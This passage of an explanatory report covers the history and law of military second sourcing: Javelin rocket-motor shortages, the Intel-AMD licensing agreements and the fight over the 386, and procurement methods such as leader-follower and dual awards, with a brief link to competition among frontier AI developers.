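# How Militaries Have Kept Several Suppliers in Business, and What That Implies for Frontier AI Developers

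## What is a second source, and why would a military pay for one?

The Javelin is a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. Only one company, Aerojet Rocketdyne, can provide its rocket motor, according to a George Mason University white paper by Olivia Letts, Jerry McGinn and Richard Beutel (2023). Aerojet's president, Ross Niebergall, acknowledged in Defense One's *Aerojet digging ‘out of this hole’ as it clears rocket backlog* (2024) that in 2023 the company was "thousands of motors behind contract" across 15 to 20 weapons programs. He did not name the programs, so the Javelin may not have been among them, but if it was, the US Army would have had no other company to buy the motor from.

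A second source is a second company qualified to supply the same item as the original supplier, or a different item that does the same job. The American armed forces insisted on second sources for computer chips in the 1960s and for many missiles and engines in the 1980s. They largely gave up the practice in the 1990s and have recently begun to ask for it again. The United States used second sources more than other countries and documented the practice best, so most of the evidence is American.

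### Sole, single and second sources

An item has a sole source when only one company can supply it. In a single-source purchase, the buyer uses one company although others exist. Federal News Network explains that, in the Pentagon's usage, those other companies could do the work but have not qualified for it. To qualify, a supplier's product must pass tests before the buyer will accept it, and for a new supplier these can cost millions of dollars. Money for tests and a promise of orders may be enough to end a single-source dependence, but ending a sole-source dependence requires somebody to build a production line and learn how to make the item, often without the drawings.

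Most of these dependencies are well below the level at which the government signs contracts. A prime contractor contracts directly with the government for a whole system and hires subcontractors for its parts. The Javelin's prime contractor is a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, with 25 major subcontractors and nearly 100 suppliers of individual parts beneath it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Up Javelin Supply Chain* (2026). The prime contractor is responsible for the finished missile, but a shortage of one component can still keep it from delivering enough of them. In July 2024, Lockheed's head of missiles, Tim Cahill, told Breaking Defense (2024) that on rocket motors the company was "still struggling to get everything we need as a builder."

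McGinn argues in *Multi-sourcing, MOSA, and producibility form next-level defense acquisition reform* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that the Pentagon generally leaves managing these lower tiers to the prime contractors, and that neither can see far down the supply chain. Letts, McGinn and Beutel cite the Pentagon's report to Congress for fiscal year 2020, in which 98 percent of second- and third-tier munitions suppliers were single or sole sources.

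### One buyer and few orders

In an ordinary market, a buyer rarely has to think about finding a second supplier, because if the only maker of a product charges too much or delivers late, other firms enter to make a profit. New firms seldom enter weapons markets in this way, for reasons that Dominy, Arnold and colleagues set out for the Pentagon in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (2011).

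One reason is that there is usually a single customer, so a cancelled program leaves the seller with no demand except foreign sales. A military service also cannot credibly promise to keep buying, because Congress approves the money year by year. Orders can shrink or stop for years. The US Army once kept more than 12,000 tanks, which at a 20-year life meant buying about 600 a year. In 1997 it bought 62 new Abrams tanks, and for many years afterwards it bought none.

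Products also last a long time. Companies typically compete once, for the contract to develop a system, and the winner may then sell it in annual lots for as long as 20 years with no rival. Development can cost tens of billions of dollars, most of which the government pays. Learning to produce in quantity is another barrier. Niebergall said in 2024 that making one or two rocket motors may not be that hard, but that very large production takes time and heavy investment. He was talking about new competitors and had good reason to stress the difficulty, but the economics support his claim.

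Established suppliers have some protection from losses. Many contracts reimburse their costs and add a fee, and the government may intervene to keep a large contractor from going bankrupt. A newcomer has no such protection, so a second supplier seldom enters the market unprompted. A military that wants one normally has to pay for it, directly or through the price of the weapon.

### Five motives, and how to measure them

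American law recognises several reasons to pay for a second source. Under a provision of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* dating from 1984, the head of an agency may exclude a particular company from a competition to establish or maintain another source. The permitted grounds include lowering overall cost, having a producer available in a national emergency, ensuring continuous supply, and preserving research capability at universities and other nonprofit institutions. The *FAR Overhaul*, a 2025 rewrite of the government's purchasing rules, requires an official who relies on the cost ground to estimate the saving and explain the estimate. It does not require a comparable figure for the other grounds. This is unfortunate, because success is measured differently for each ground, and a second source can succeed on one while failing on another.

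The most obvious reason for a second source is continuity of supply. If a strike or a hurricane stops one plant, the other keeps producing. The natural measure is how many months of deliveries the armed forces would lose, after using up their stocks, if the first supplier stopped tomorrow. Lockheed Martin's plans for the Javelin include qualifying a second source for higher-risk components, holding reserves of high-value items, and keeping lead times for essential parts under 52 weeks. Reserves can partly replace a second source, but only until they run out.

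A military may also want a lower price. A company that could lose part of next year's order has a reason to bid less for it. To measure the effect, an analyst adds up everything the government paid both companies, including tooling and qualification, and compares the total with what the first company would have charged as the only supplier. That last figure can only be estimated, and the result can depend on how the analyst estimates it. *Keep the Process Natural*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, points to many instances in which competition raised costs, for example where the one-off investments were large.

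Sometimes a buyer wants a second source because it is dissatisfied with the first supplier's conduct. The Air Force had this motive when it brought in General Electric to compete with Pratt & Whitney, whose fighter engine kept giving trouble. To judge whether a rival helped, a buyer can compare late deliveries, failures in service and warranty terms before and after the rival appeared. A buyer without a rival supplier has weaker ways to improve a supplier's performance. In 2022 Raytheon had between 35 and 50 people working with Aerojet on schedules and quality, according to Defense One's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Struggling to Deliver Rocket Motors, Raytheon CEO Says* (2022), but Raytheon's chief executive, Greg Hayes, still called Aerojet "the weak link" in the supply chain.

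Supply can also improve without more competition. In 2023, L3Harris bought Aerojet, and the Pentagon gave Aerojet $216 million to expand. By May 2025, Aerojet had supplied as many primary rocket motors for a group of Raytheon programs as in all of 2024, a Raytheon executive said in Defense News' *Raytheon says rocket motor squeeze still constrains missile output* (2025). Motor supply still limited missile output, but the improvement came before any new entrant had matched Aerojet's scale.

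A fourth motive is the ability to raise production quickly in a war. In early 2023 Ukraine was firing about as many Excalibur guided artillery shells in a month as the United States made in a year, according to figures cited by Letts, McGinn and Beutel. The measure of this ability is the total output that all suppliers could reach within a fixed time after an order. For the Javelin, Lockheed Martin's *Innovating for Excellence* gives a plan to raise output from 2,400 missiles a year to 3,960 by late 2026, or 65 percent, and the existing suppliers each needed eight to ten months to prepare. A second source that has already qualified can skip the qualification tests, but its spare capacity costs money every year in peacetime.

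The last motive, competing ideas, is the hardest to measure, because counting the teams able to bid for the next system reveals little about the quality of their ideas. Two design teams may find different answers to the same problem, and the loser of one contest keeps the skills to enter the next. Dominy and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to bring a firm back once it has left a market. But the economist William Rogerson, whose 1989 work they draw on, treats the profit from a long production run as the prize for which companies innovate. Splitting the run between two companies shrinks the prize for each, so in theory a second source could also weaken the incentive to innovate.

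### Factories, designs and owners

"Two suppliers" can mean two plants making the same missile or two firms developing different designs. The first arrangement may satisfy a buyer who wants more missiles quickly, but it offers almost nothing to one who wants competing ideas.

In build-to-print production, a second company makes an item from the first company's drawings, so both deliver the same design. The alternative is a form, fit and function specification, which fixes the item's size, connections and performance but lets each supplier design the inside. Neither arrangement determines who owns the companies.

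| What the state keeps several of | What this protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factories making one design | Fire, flood or a strike at one site; too little output | A fault in the design; trouble at a common owner |
| Designs | A fault in one of them | Trouble at a common owner; a part or material that all the designs need |
| Independent owners | Bankruptcy, refusal to sell, bad management, a monopoly price | A fault in a design they all make; a supplier or a local hazard they share |

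In shipbuilding, these counts can differ widely. By Dominy and colleagues' count, six active yards built the US Navy's major ships in 2011, all controlled by two companies, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. A decision by one company could have affected several yards, whereas a storm at one yard would have left the other five working.

Ownership was also at issue when Lockheed Martin tried to buy Aerojet in December 2020. Raytheon objected that the deal would give one of its chief competitors control of the rocket-motor market, and federal antitrust regulators blocked it in 2022. Aerojet's chief executive and chairman then fought publicly while the company's deliveries to Raytheon got worse. More factories owned by Aerojet would not have resolved Raytheon's objection or the leadership dispute.

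Suppliers with separate owners can still be vulnerable to the same accident. In the 1980s two companies, PEPCON and Kerr-McGee, made ammonium perchlorate, the chemical that supplies oxygen to the fuel in virtually all solid rockets. Their plants stood within a mile and a half of each other near Las Vegas, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. On May 4, 1988, explosions levelled the PEPCON plant and killed two people. They also injured 13 workers at Kerr-McGee, none of whom were hospitalized, according to OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*. The country lost more than half of its capacity to make the chemical, the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Plans on Track Despite Blast at Plant* (1989) reported. An advisory group then had to ration the remaining supply between the space shuttle and the military, according to *Solid Rocket Motors*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Having a second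 supplier preserved some production, but a larger blast might have destroyed both plants.

The loss of both plants would have been a shared failure (engineers say "common-cause failure"), in which a single cause disrupts several suppliers at once. Such causes are often hard to see. Northrop Grumman, long the only other large American maker of solid rocket motors, buys many of its parts from the same lower-tier supplier as Aerojet, so a breakdown there could delay both companies.

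### From the 1960s to 2026

Washington has changed its mind about paying for duplicate suppliers more than once:

- 1960s: The US military requires chip makers to develop domestic second sources for identical parts, an arrangement that Intel's later licences to AMD would resemble.
- 1984: Congress passes the Competition in Contracting Act, and General Electric and Pratt & Whitney begin their contest for Air Force fighter engines.
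- 1993: Pentagon officials encourage mergers at a dinner for company heads; prime contractors eventually fall from 51 to 5, by a Pentagon count in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.
- 2011: Congress and the Pentagon end the program for a second engine for the F-35 fighter.
- 2025: A Pentagon memo calls for at least two qualified sources for "critical program content," while L3Harris (2025) remains the only maker of Javelin motors.
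- 2026: The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, commits to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business.

Debates on frontier AI now draw on this record because only a few companies train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, entry is very expensive, and the Pentagon has already found itself depending on one company's model. People who want the state to keep several of these developers in business can cite second sourcing as a case in which a government paid for rivals that the market would not have sustained.

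## Why did chip makers license their rivals in the 1970s, and why did they stop?

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American chip companies routinely licensed the designs of their successful products to competitors. Large customers often refused to use a chip that only one company could make, so a chip company that wanted their orders had to license a second manufacturer. The practice largely ended when Intel, which made the microprocessors in most personal computers, decided not to license its 386 chip to competitors.

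### What the military required

Once engineers have designed a missile's electronics around a particular chip, they cannot easily replace it, so the missile will be late if the chip's maker has production problems or leaves the business. To reduce this risk, the US military required its chip suppliers to develop a domestic second source that could make an electronically and functionally identical chip, according to the economist David Mowery in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). Companies complied by exchanging designs and sharing enough knowledge of their production processes for the copy to match the original.

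Mowery places this requirement in the industry's early decades but gives no specific date and cites no regulation. Other accounts support him. Dave House, who ran Intel's microprocessor group, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008) that buyers, and "particularly the Government," insisted on several manufacturers. Employ America, a research group, describes "second source" contracts from the Defense Department. These are all recollections or histories written decades later. They are good evidence that the requirement existed, but weaker evidence of how strictly the military enforced it.

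The military had this power because it was almost the only customer at first. The table uses Mowery's figures for American sales of integrated circuits, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Total US shipments ($ million) | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 |
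| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 |

The government bought far more chips in 1978 than in 1965, but other buyers' purchases grew much faster. The government's share probably includes purchases by NASA and other civilian agencies, as a related data series from Mowery does, so the military's own share would have been even lower.

By the 1980s the Pentagon could no longer steer the chip industry. In 1980 it began a program to obtain advanced high-speed chips for military use, planning to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years. The program took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Mowery attributes this to the government's limited influence in a market dominated by commercial buyers. Governments may have the same difficulty with AI companies, since they are minor customers there too.

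Mowery thinks the second-source rule not only protected the military's supplies but also spread designs and know-how, which helped new companies enter the industry and try different technical approaches. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the rule, because other policies had similar effects. Under a 1956 antitrust settlement, for example, AT&T had to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

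### What a licensee received

In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Following "ICE" Module of Trial* (1994), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described two ways a second company could learn to make a chip. One was reverse engineering, in which the company took the original chip apart, studied it and designed a compatible one. Permission to do this protected the company from a lawsuit, but the original maker gave it little or no help, and the work often took a long time.

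A technology transfer was much faster. The original maker handed over a magnetic tape containing the chip's detailed design. The licensee used the tape to produce masks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit's pattern onto silicon. The licensee also needed to know how to run the production process. Intel and its competitor Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) called the full set of information the "Manufacturing Package" in one contract. A California appeals court described it as a "how-to-kit" in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corporation*. The package was roughly the chip equivalent of a technical data package for a weapon.

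One delivery of the design was seldom enough, because the original maker kept revising the chip. Intel later had to pay AMD damages partly because it failed to deliver updates to one version of its 286 processor on time and in proper form, as Michael Slater (1992) reported in *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages*.

The licensee also needed permission to use the original maker's patents and copyrights. The copyrights mattered because many processors contain microcode, a built-in program that controls the chip's internal operations. The original maker could withhold some features. Intel did not want AMD to compete in debugging tools, so a 1984 agreement restricted AMD's use of the circuits that let engineers watch the inside of a running processor. AMD could receive these circuits on the design tape but had to leave them unconnected to the chip's external pins.

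In return, the licensee paid cash or a royalty on each sale, or offered its own designs. Intel and AMD used a formula that gave each chip points based on its size and complexity. Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps* compares these points to frequent flyer miles, which a company could redeem for a new technology.

Customers used the data sheet, the published specification of what a chip does, to judge whether two chips were interchangeable. The district court found that a second source's chip had to perform to the data sheet but did not have to be identical inside. The advantage of a copy made from the original tape was that it was likely to match the original in ways the data sheet left out, though it would probably also reproduce any mistake in the design.

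### Why a seller might want a rival

Customers had good reason to fear depending on one chip maker. *A Case Study in Realizing the American Dream* (Skornia 1984), an admiring history of AMD by its general counsel, describes a memory chip that AMD released before Intel and Texas Instruments had theirs ready. Hughes Aircraft and other military contractors designed it into their systems. The competitors' chips turned out to be better, but redesigning the systems to use them would have caused costly delays. AMD therefore kept a monopoly on these projects, with high profit margins, although almost everybody else had rejected the chip.

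Once a customer has spent money designing a product around a chip, the seller is tempted to raise the chip's price. A customer who foresees this may decide not to adopt the chip, even if the seller promises to keep the price low. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a monopolist can sometimes earn more by arranging for a competitor to enter later. Licensing a competitor is more credible than promising a low price because the seller cannot easily take the licence back.

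Suppose a computer maker needs one chip in each of two years. Each chip is worth $100 to it and costs $20 to make. Before buying the first chip, the computer maker must spend money designing a machine around it. The computer maker and the chip maker agree on the first year's price before that spending, but the chip maker sets the second year's price afterwards. It will charge the full $100 if it is the only seller, but competition will push the price down to $20 if a licensed rival is also selling the chip by the second year.

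| Cost of designing in the chip | Sole seller | Seller that licenses a rival |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Charges $50, then $100; earns $110 | Charges $130, then $20; earns $110 |
| $130 | Cannot make the sale; earns nothing | Charges $50, then $20; earns $30 |

When the design costs $50, the licence makes no difference to the seller's total profit. A sole seller can offset a high second-year price by charging less in the first year, while a seller with a licensed rival can charge more at the start because the buyer expects a low price later.

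When the design costs $130, a sole seller would have to pay the computer maker, who could keep the money and never build the machine, $30 to take the first chip. With the licence, the seller can charge $50 and still win the order. This matches Farrell and Gallini's finding that the commitment can raise profits when setup costs are large but typically adds nothing when they are small.

The example considers only price, which a long-term contract could in principle fix. A contract that guarantees quality or prompt delivery is much harder to write. Andrea Shepard argued in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) that a seller commits itself to better quality by licensing a competitor, because customers can then go elsewhere if it lets them down.

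Shepard's version is closer to what people in the industry remember. House told the Computer History Museum that buyers wanted several manufacturers because production was unpredictable and quality "wasn't that good." He had come from the minicomputer business and thought licensing rivals made no sense. He said Intel spent about 15 percent of its revenue on research and development to beat its competitors, then gave them the winning product. In return, Intel got customers who were willing to adopt the product at all.

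### IBM's demand

AMD had been a second source since its founding in 1969. In the mid-1970s it sold a reverse-engineered version of Intel's 8080 microprocessor, and in 1976 the two companies signed a licence covering patents and microcode. But when Intel introduced the more powerful 8086 in 1978, it chose other partners. Skornia identifies them as Mostek in the United States and Siemens in Europe.

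AMD instead licensed a competing processor, the Z8000, from Zilog. AMD advertised the Z8000 as better than Intel's 8086, and on several technical measures it was, but most customers still chose the 8086. AMD's chief executive, Jerry Sanders, told Skornia "I'm makin' the wrong parts" when he came back from Europe in the summer of 1981.

Although the military often demanded second sources, the customer behind Intel's deal to license the 8086 family to AMD was IBM. IBM usually made its own chips, but it was late to the personal computer market and had no time to develop a processor. For its first PC, launched in August 1981, it chose the Intel 8088, a variant of the 8086. According to Tom Halfhill's *How Intel Got Big* (2009), IBM told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers to secure IBM's supply and get lower prices. Skornia also writes that IBM strongly encouraged the agreement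 with AMD.

Accounts differ on which second sources Intel already had. Abort Retry Fail, a newsletter on computing history, names Fujitsu and Siemens, and reports that IBM wanted a domestic company. Skornia, who was AMD's lawyer at the time, includes Mostek, an American company, in his list. His role probably makes him the better witness, though not a neutral one. He adds that Mostek had made "virtually nothing" of its licence. If so, IBM had a licensed domestic second source but could not rely on it for chips.

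Skornia reports that in the last quarter of 1983 Intel shipped 1.1 million 8088s and AMD shipped 260,000. In the next quarter Intel shipped 1.2 million and AMD 475,000, which raised AMD's share of their combined sales to IBM from less than 20 percent to nearly 30 percent. AMD had become the second supplier IBM wanted, and it was growing quickly by selling Intel's own design in competition with Intel.

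### The fight over the 386

Intel and AMD announced their agreement in October 1981 and signed it in February 1982. It was to last ten years, though either company could cancel after five with a year's notice. AMD could at first pay cash for the rights to the 8086 and certain other products. It would have to earn the rights to later chips by developing products that Intel wanted, and Intel could earn rights to AMD's chips in the same way. In 1984 the companies amended the agreement so that AMD could also make the 286, in exchange for substantial royalties.

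AMD and Intel understood their contract differently, as the Supreme Court of California recounted in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (1994). AMD believed it had entered a partnership in which each company would develop part of a shared range of products, while Intel saw "little more than an armed truce" in which they would bargain hard over each new chip.

In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the only source of the 386, its first 32-bit processor in the 8086 family. AMD could earn the right to make the 386 only if Intel accepted enough of AMD's products, so Intel secretly decided to accept no more of them. One product it turned down was a graphics chip that it had promised to take if the two companies could agree on the specifications. An arbitrator later found that Intel had made no real attempt to reach agreement.

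Slater quotes internal notes that show why Intel kept this secret. Intel managers believed that having no second source would be best for the company, but that announcing this would limit the market for the 386. They planned to keep up a "business as usual posture in the marketplace." This is good evidence for the theory that a second source reassures customers. For about two years, Intel kept customers believing in a second source while making sure that there would not be one.

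In April 1987 AMD asked a court to order the private arbitration that the contract required for disputes. Intel then gave notice that it would end the agreement. The arbitration lasted four and a half years, with 355 days of hearings before a retired judge, Barton Phelps. Phelps ruled in 1990 that AMD had not earned the rights to the 386, because it had produced no designs that Intel was obliged to accept. He also ruled that Intel had broken its duty to deal in good faith.

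Phelps announced the remedies in early 1992. AMD had asked for $2.2 billion and received about $15 million, all of it for Intel's failures to deliver information on older chips. Phelps thought AMD should have gone to arbitration in mid-1985, or begun reverse engineering the 386 as soon as it became available in July 1986. He wrote that he would have awarded AMD more than $268 million if it had not been so slow.

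By then AMD no longer needed Intel's design, because it had reverse engineered the chip and had its own version, the Am386, in production by March 1991. It still needed protection from Intel's lawsuits, which Phelps provided by granting AMD a permanent, royalty-free right to use any Intel intellectual property in the Am386.

A state appeals court revoked that right in June 1993 (*Court Revokes AMD Rights to 386 Technology*, Los Angeles Times, 1993). On December 30, 1994, the Supreme Court of California restored it by four votes to three. The majority held only that an arbitrator may choose any remedy rationally related to the contract and the breach, unless the parties have agreed on stricter limits. It did not decide whether Phelps had been right about the 386. The dissenting judges pointed out that AMD got better terms than an ordinary second source, since it paid no royalties and could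 sell a chip it considered faster than Intel's.

This was a legal victory for AMD, but the contract had failed to give customers a second supplier of the 386. Intel introduced the chip in 1985 and its successor, the 486, in 1989. For more than four years after the 386 became available in July 1986, customers could buy it only from Intel.

### Why no customer could insist

Intel's managers had several reasons to think they could do without a second source. In a lecture that Halfhill reported, the business historian Richard Tedlow noted that the 386 had cost more than $100 million to develop, twice as much as the 286. It was also the best processor Intel had designed. Intel lost $173 million in 1986 and badly needed the profits.

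Manufacturing had also improved. House and his colleagues planned to make the 386 in more than one factory, so that an earthquake or fire at one would not stop production. The Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor sole source decision oral history panel* (2008) calls this "internal second sourcing." This protected customers against the loss of a plant, but not against a monopoly price.

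Claude Leglise, the 386's marketing manager, recalled that six companies were already selling 32-bit processors when it came out. But the 386 could directly run the software customers had written for Intel's earlier chips, and rewriting that software for a different processor was expensive. Most customers had already paid to design Intel's chips into their products, so Intel had much less need to reassure them.

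Only a very powerful customer could have made Intel change its mind. The military, as the table above suggests, had become too small a buyer. IBM had been strong enough in 1981, but other companies were now making PCs that ran the same software, and Intel could sell to them too. According to Abort Retry Fail, IBM had little interest in the 386 anyway, because it was trying to bring its chip production in-house. Compaq, which beat IBM to market with the first 386-based PC in 1986, was not very worried about having a second source.

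Intel profited from the decision. By Tedlow's figures, it had 30 percent of the market for the 8088, 65 percent for the 286 and all of it for the 386. In 1987 it made a profit of $248 million. House told the Computer History Museum that companies stopped licensing second sources for their successful products after the 386.

### What the licences left behind

AMD survived the end of the partnership, partly with the help of old licences. The 1976 agreement let AMD copy "microcodes contained in Intel microcomputers," although Intel had no microprocessors with microcode at the time. The companies later fought in court over what those words covered, with a great deal of money at stake. In 1992 a jury found that AMD had not proved they covered the microcode in Intel's 287, a companion chip for arithmetic (Slater, 1992, *AMD Loses 287 Microcode Case*). AMD expected to have to delay its version of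 the 486. But by a 1994 trial before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Intel accepted for the purposes of that case that AMD could copy the 486's microcode under the 1976 licence. The companies were now fighting over about 250 lines of that microcode, which served the debugging circuits.

AMD learned to design its own processors that ran the same software as Intel's. Halfhill estimates that it took about 15 years to match Intel's designs. After that, AMD sometimes led, as when it extended the 8086 family to 64 bits while Intel was trying to move customers to an incompatible design. Intel eventually adopted AMD's extensions. In 2009 AMD had about 20 percent of the market for these processors, roughly the share it had held as a licensed second source in the early 1980s.

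Customers arguably gained more from this later rivalry than from the original licences. When AMD made chips from Intel's tape, customers got a second factory under separate ownership. AMD's own processors also gave them a second design, with different strengths and, presumably, different faults.

Companies that tried to enter later, without AMD's history, mostly failed. Transmeta began selling compatible processors in 2000 and left the business in 2005. Montalvo Systems spent an estimated $74 million and closed without releasing a chip. Licences alone do not explain AMD's survival. Phelps found that Intel products made up only about 10 percent of AMD's sales in 1985, so the company had other products to sell while it was locked out of the 386.

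## How does a government set up a second source for a weapon?

IBM got a second source by telling Intel to license one, but a military has more to arrange for a weapon. It often starts looking for a second source only after the first supplier has fallen behind. By then the weapon is already in service, and only one company has experience making it. The military needs legal authority to place orders with a newcomer and a way for the newcomer to learn the work.

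### The power to exclude a supplier

*Competition in Defense Acquisition* (Boger, Greer and Liao, 1989) dates the American government's rule of buying competitively to 1809. Agencies still bought most major weapons from a single supplier. After an outcry over $640 toilet covers and $436 hammers, Congress passed the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which made "full and open competition" the rule, meaning that every responsible company may bid. An official who wants to buy without competition must fit the purchase into one of a few exceptions and usually justify it in writing.

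Open bidding rarely produces a second source for a weapon already in production, because the current maker has had more practice. Suppose each doubling of a company's total output cuts its unit cost by 15 percent. A newcomer that has made 250 missiles will have almost twice the unit cost of a rival that has made 4,000, even if their first missiles cost the same. The newcomer would lose an open competition, and so would never make enough missiles to catch up.

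An agency can avoid this by using its legal power to exclude the current maker from a purchase. The remaining companies then compete in the usual way. The *FAR Overhaul* keeps this power. The six grounds for using it also include a history of high demand and a critical need for medical, safety or emergency supplies. The agency head or a delegate must sign a separate written finding for each purchase.

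Since February 1, 2026, Pentagon offices have also had to follow the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6* (2026). It lets an office exclude the current maker from part of a purchase. An office buying 1,000 missiles, for example, might reserve 300 for other companies and leave the current maker the rest. An office that expects to save money has to discuss start-up, factory and contract administration costs, including the cost of administering two contracts, and the most economical order size. An office preparing for an emergency has to compare present capacity with wartime needs and project how long a new supplier would take to fill the gap. The general regulation doesn't require this comparison.

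The office must also consider whether the excluded company might lose the ability to make the item. A long exclusion could otherwise replace one sole source with another.

The same regulation lets officials stay with one supplier under certain conditions. They may treat a follow-on contract for a major system as available from only one company if competition would cause unacceptable delays or duplicate substantial costs that the government does not expect to recover. A second weapons factory almost always duplicates substantial costs, so an office that does not want one can often justify keeping a single supplier.

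Sole-source buying may also become easier. In June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed letting a Pentagon contracting officer approve sole-source awards of up to $10 million, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The limit in the 2025 text is $900,000. The change would matter more for components than for whole missiles, but most of the military's sole-source dependencies are in components.

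Agencies are using the 2025 text while the council writes permanent rules. By late September 2026, the council had begun eight of 12 planned rulemakings and had given no date for finishing those it had just proposed, as Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. But the council cannot remove the power to exclude a supplier, because that power comes from a statute.

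### Six methods

Even if a government excludes the current supplier, any other supplier still needs a design to build. Governments and their contractors have used six main methods to solve this problem.

| Method | Who owns the design | Who pays to set up the second supplier | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-to-print: the newcomer works from existing drawings | Usually the developer, but the government must have the right to share the drawings | The government | Stable, well-documented items that must be identical |
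| Directed licensing: the government has the developer license a competitor | The developer | The government, through fees or a higher price | Items whose drawings the government may not share |
| Leader-follower: the government pays the developer to teach a competitor | The developer | The government | Complex items with long production runs |
| Dual awards: two companies develop different designs | Each company owns its own | The government, often with some company money | Large subsystems such as engines |
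| Competitive subcontracting: the government has the prime contractor qualify two makers of a part | The prime contractor or its suppliers | The government, usually through the prime contract | Ammunition and other interchangeable items |
| Prime-funded: the prime contractor finds another supplier on its own initiative | The prime contractor or its suppliers | The prime contractor, which may recover some of the cost | Parts that are holding up deliveries |

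These methods have no standard timetable, because the time qualification takes depends heavily on the item. A company copying a design that has already passed its tests mainly has to show that its factory can reproduce it. A company with a new design has to develop it and put it through the full set of tests, which normally takes much longer. A new component may need testing by itself and inside the weapon. If the product will soon be obsolete, a second source may qualify too late to be useful.

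### Copying a design

To use build-to-print, the government needs a technical data package and permission to give it to another manufacturer. Under long-standing Pentagon rules, that permission depends mostly on who paid for development. If the government paid for all of it, officials can normally give the drawings to anyone. If the company paid for all of it, officials can generally use the drawings inside the government but cannot have a competitor manufacture from them. If both paid, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which let another company use the data for government work but not for commercial sales.

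The Pentagon's November 2025 reforms call for government purpose rights at the critical interfaces where parts of a system connect, according to WilmerHale's *Defense Acquisition System Reforms* (2025). These rights would help a company design a replacement part that fits but would not let it copy the inside of the original, so they are much more useful for competing designs than for build-to-print.

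If the government lacks the rights to have a second company build a weapon, it can use directed licensing, in which the developer grants that company the rights. The government can write this obligation into the development contract or negotiate it later, probably at a higher price. The licence's value depends on what the developer must hand over besides permission and whether it must keep sending updates, as was the case with AMD's licences from Intel.

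In a leader-follower arrangement, a weapon's developer or sole producer also teaches one or more other companies, called followers, to make it. The *FAR Overhaul* describes this help as "assistance and proprietary know-how" and calls the arrangement an "extraordinary acquisition technique". The earlier rules, in *Subpart 17.4* (2025), allowed it only when no other company could meet the need without the leader's help, and limited that help to what the follower needed to produce the item. The *FAR Overhaul* leaves such limits to each agency's procedures.

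The government can arrange the contracts in several ways. It can give the leader the whole order and require it to subcontract part of the work to the follower. It can buy from the follower directly and pay the leader to teach it. Or it can hire the follower and have it pay the leader for help. If the follower is a subcontractor, the leader has some control over its own future competitor. The earlier rules reduced this risk by giving the government the right to approve subcontracts between the two companies.

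The Air Force used leader-follower in the 1970s for the ACES II ejection seat. It wanted one standard seat for the A-10, F-15 and F-16, and expected the combined orders to support a long production run. It also wanted the seat's maker to face continuing competition. A competing design would have defeated the purpose of a standard seat, so the Air Force had the original company help a second company qualify to make identical seats.

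This meant paying for the follower's qualification and for government tests. The follower's first seats also cost more because it had to buy tooling and learn the work. The savings from competition reportedly more than covered these costs, but the evidence is thin. Officials chose the method on a subjective judgment that it would save money, and the claim that it succeeded comes from a 1979 analysis, done before the Air Force had received most of its F-16s. The case is better evidence that a follower can learn to make a complex, safety-critical product than that the government saved money over the whole run.

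### Competing designs and competing parts

With dual awards, two companies build different designs to the same form, fit and function specification, as they did for fighter engines, so the government doesn't have to arrange a technology transfer. Each company may invest its own research money in the hope of winning a larger share of production. But the government has to manage two contractors and qualify two products, and the companies may compete for the same scarce parts. Dual awards are therefore hard to justify without large orders.

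The Pentagon recently ordered its offices to keep competing suppliers at least up to initial production, a policy it calls the "two-to-production standard", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*. An office could meet this standard and still choose a single supplier for the long production run that follows, which would leave it without a lasting second source.

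Competitive subcontracting applies the same idea further down the supply chain. In 1973 the Air Force was developing an armor-piercing round for the GAU-8/A, the 30-millimeter cannon of the A-10 attack aircraft. It required General Electric, the prime contractor, to hire two competing ammunition subcontractors. Each of these then found two competing sources for the cartridge case, the propellant and the penetrator (the part that pierces the armor).

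The estimated cost of developing the ammunition rose 63 percent, from $9.2 million to $15 million. The price of a round reportedly came out 80 percent below the original estimate. If that estimate had been $10 a round, for illustration, the $8 saved on each round would have covered the extra $5.8 million in development costs after 725,000 rounds. Starting in fiscal year 1978, the Air Force bought the ammunition directly from Aerojet and Honeywell under competitive contracts.

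The 80 percent figure probably overstates how much competition saved. It compares the price with an early estimate, which may have been too high, rather than with what a single supplier would have charged. The contractors also improved the round's components during development, and some of those improvements might have happened without competition. But the Air Force did end up with two companies able to supply the round, which is a clearer success than the saving.

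Today prime contractors are often more willing than the government to pay for a second source. A prime contractor whose supplier is late will usually try to help that supplier before looking for another. If this fails, it may use overhead funds to qualify a new supplier, or persuade the new supplier to pay for its own tooling in return for expected orders. Either way the money is limited, because the prime contractor does not want to raise its prices much. It also has a much stronger interest in delivering this year's missiles on time than in paying for spare capacity that only a war would require.

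### How the transfer fails

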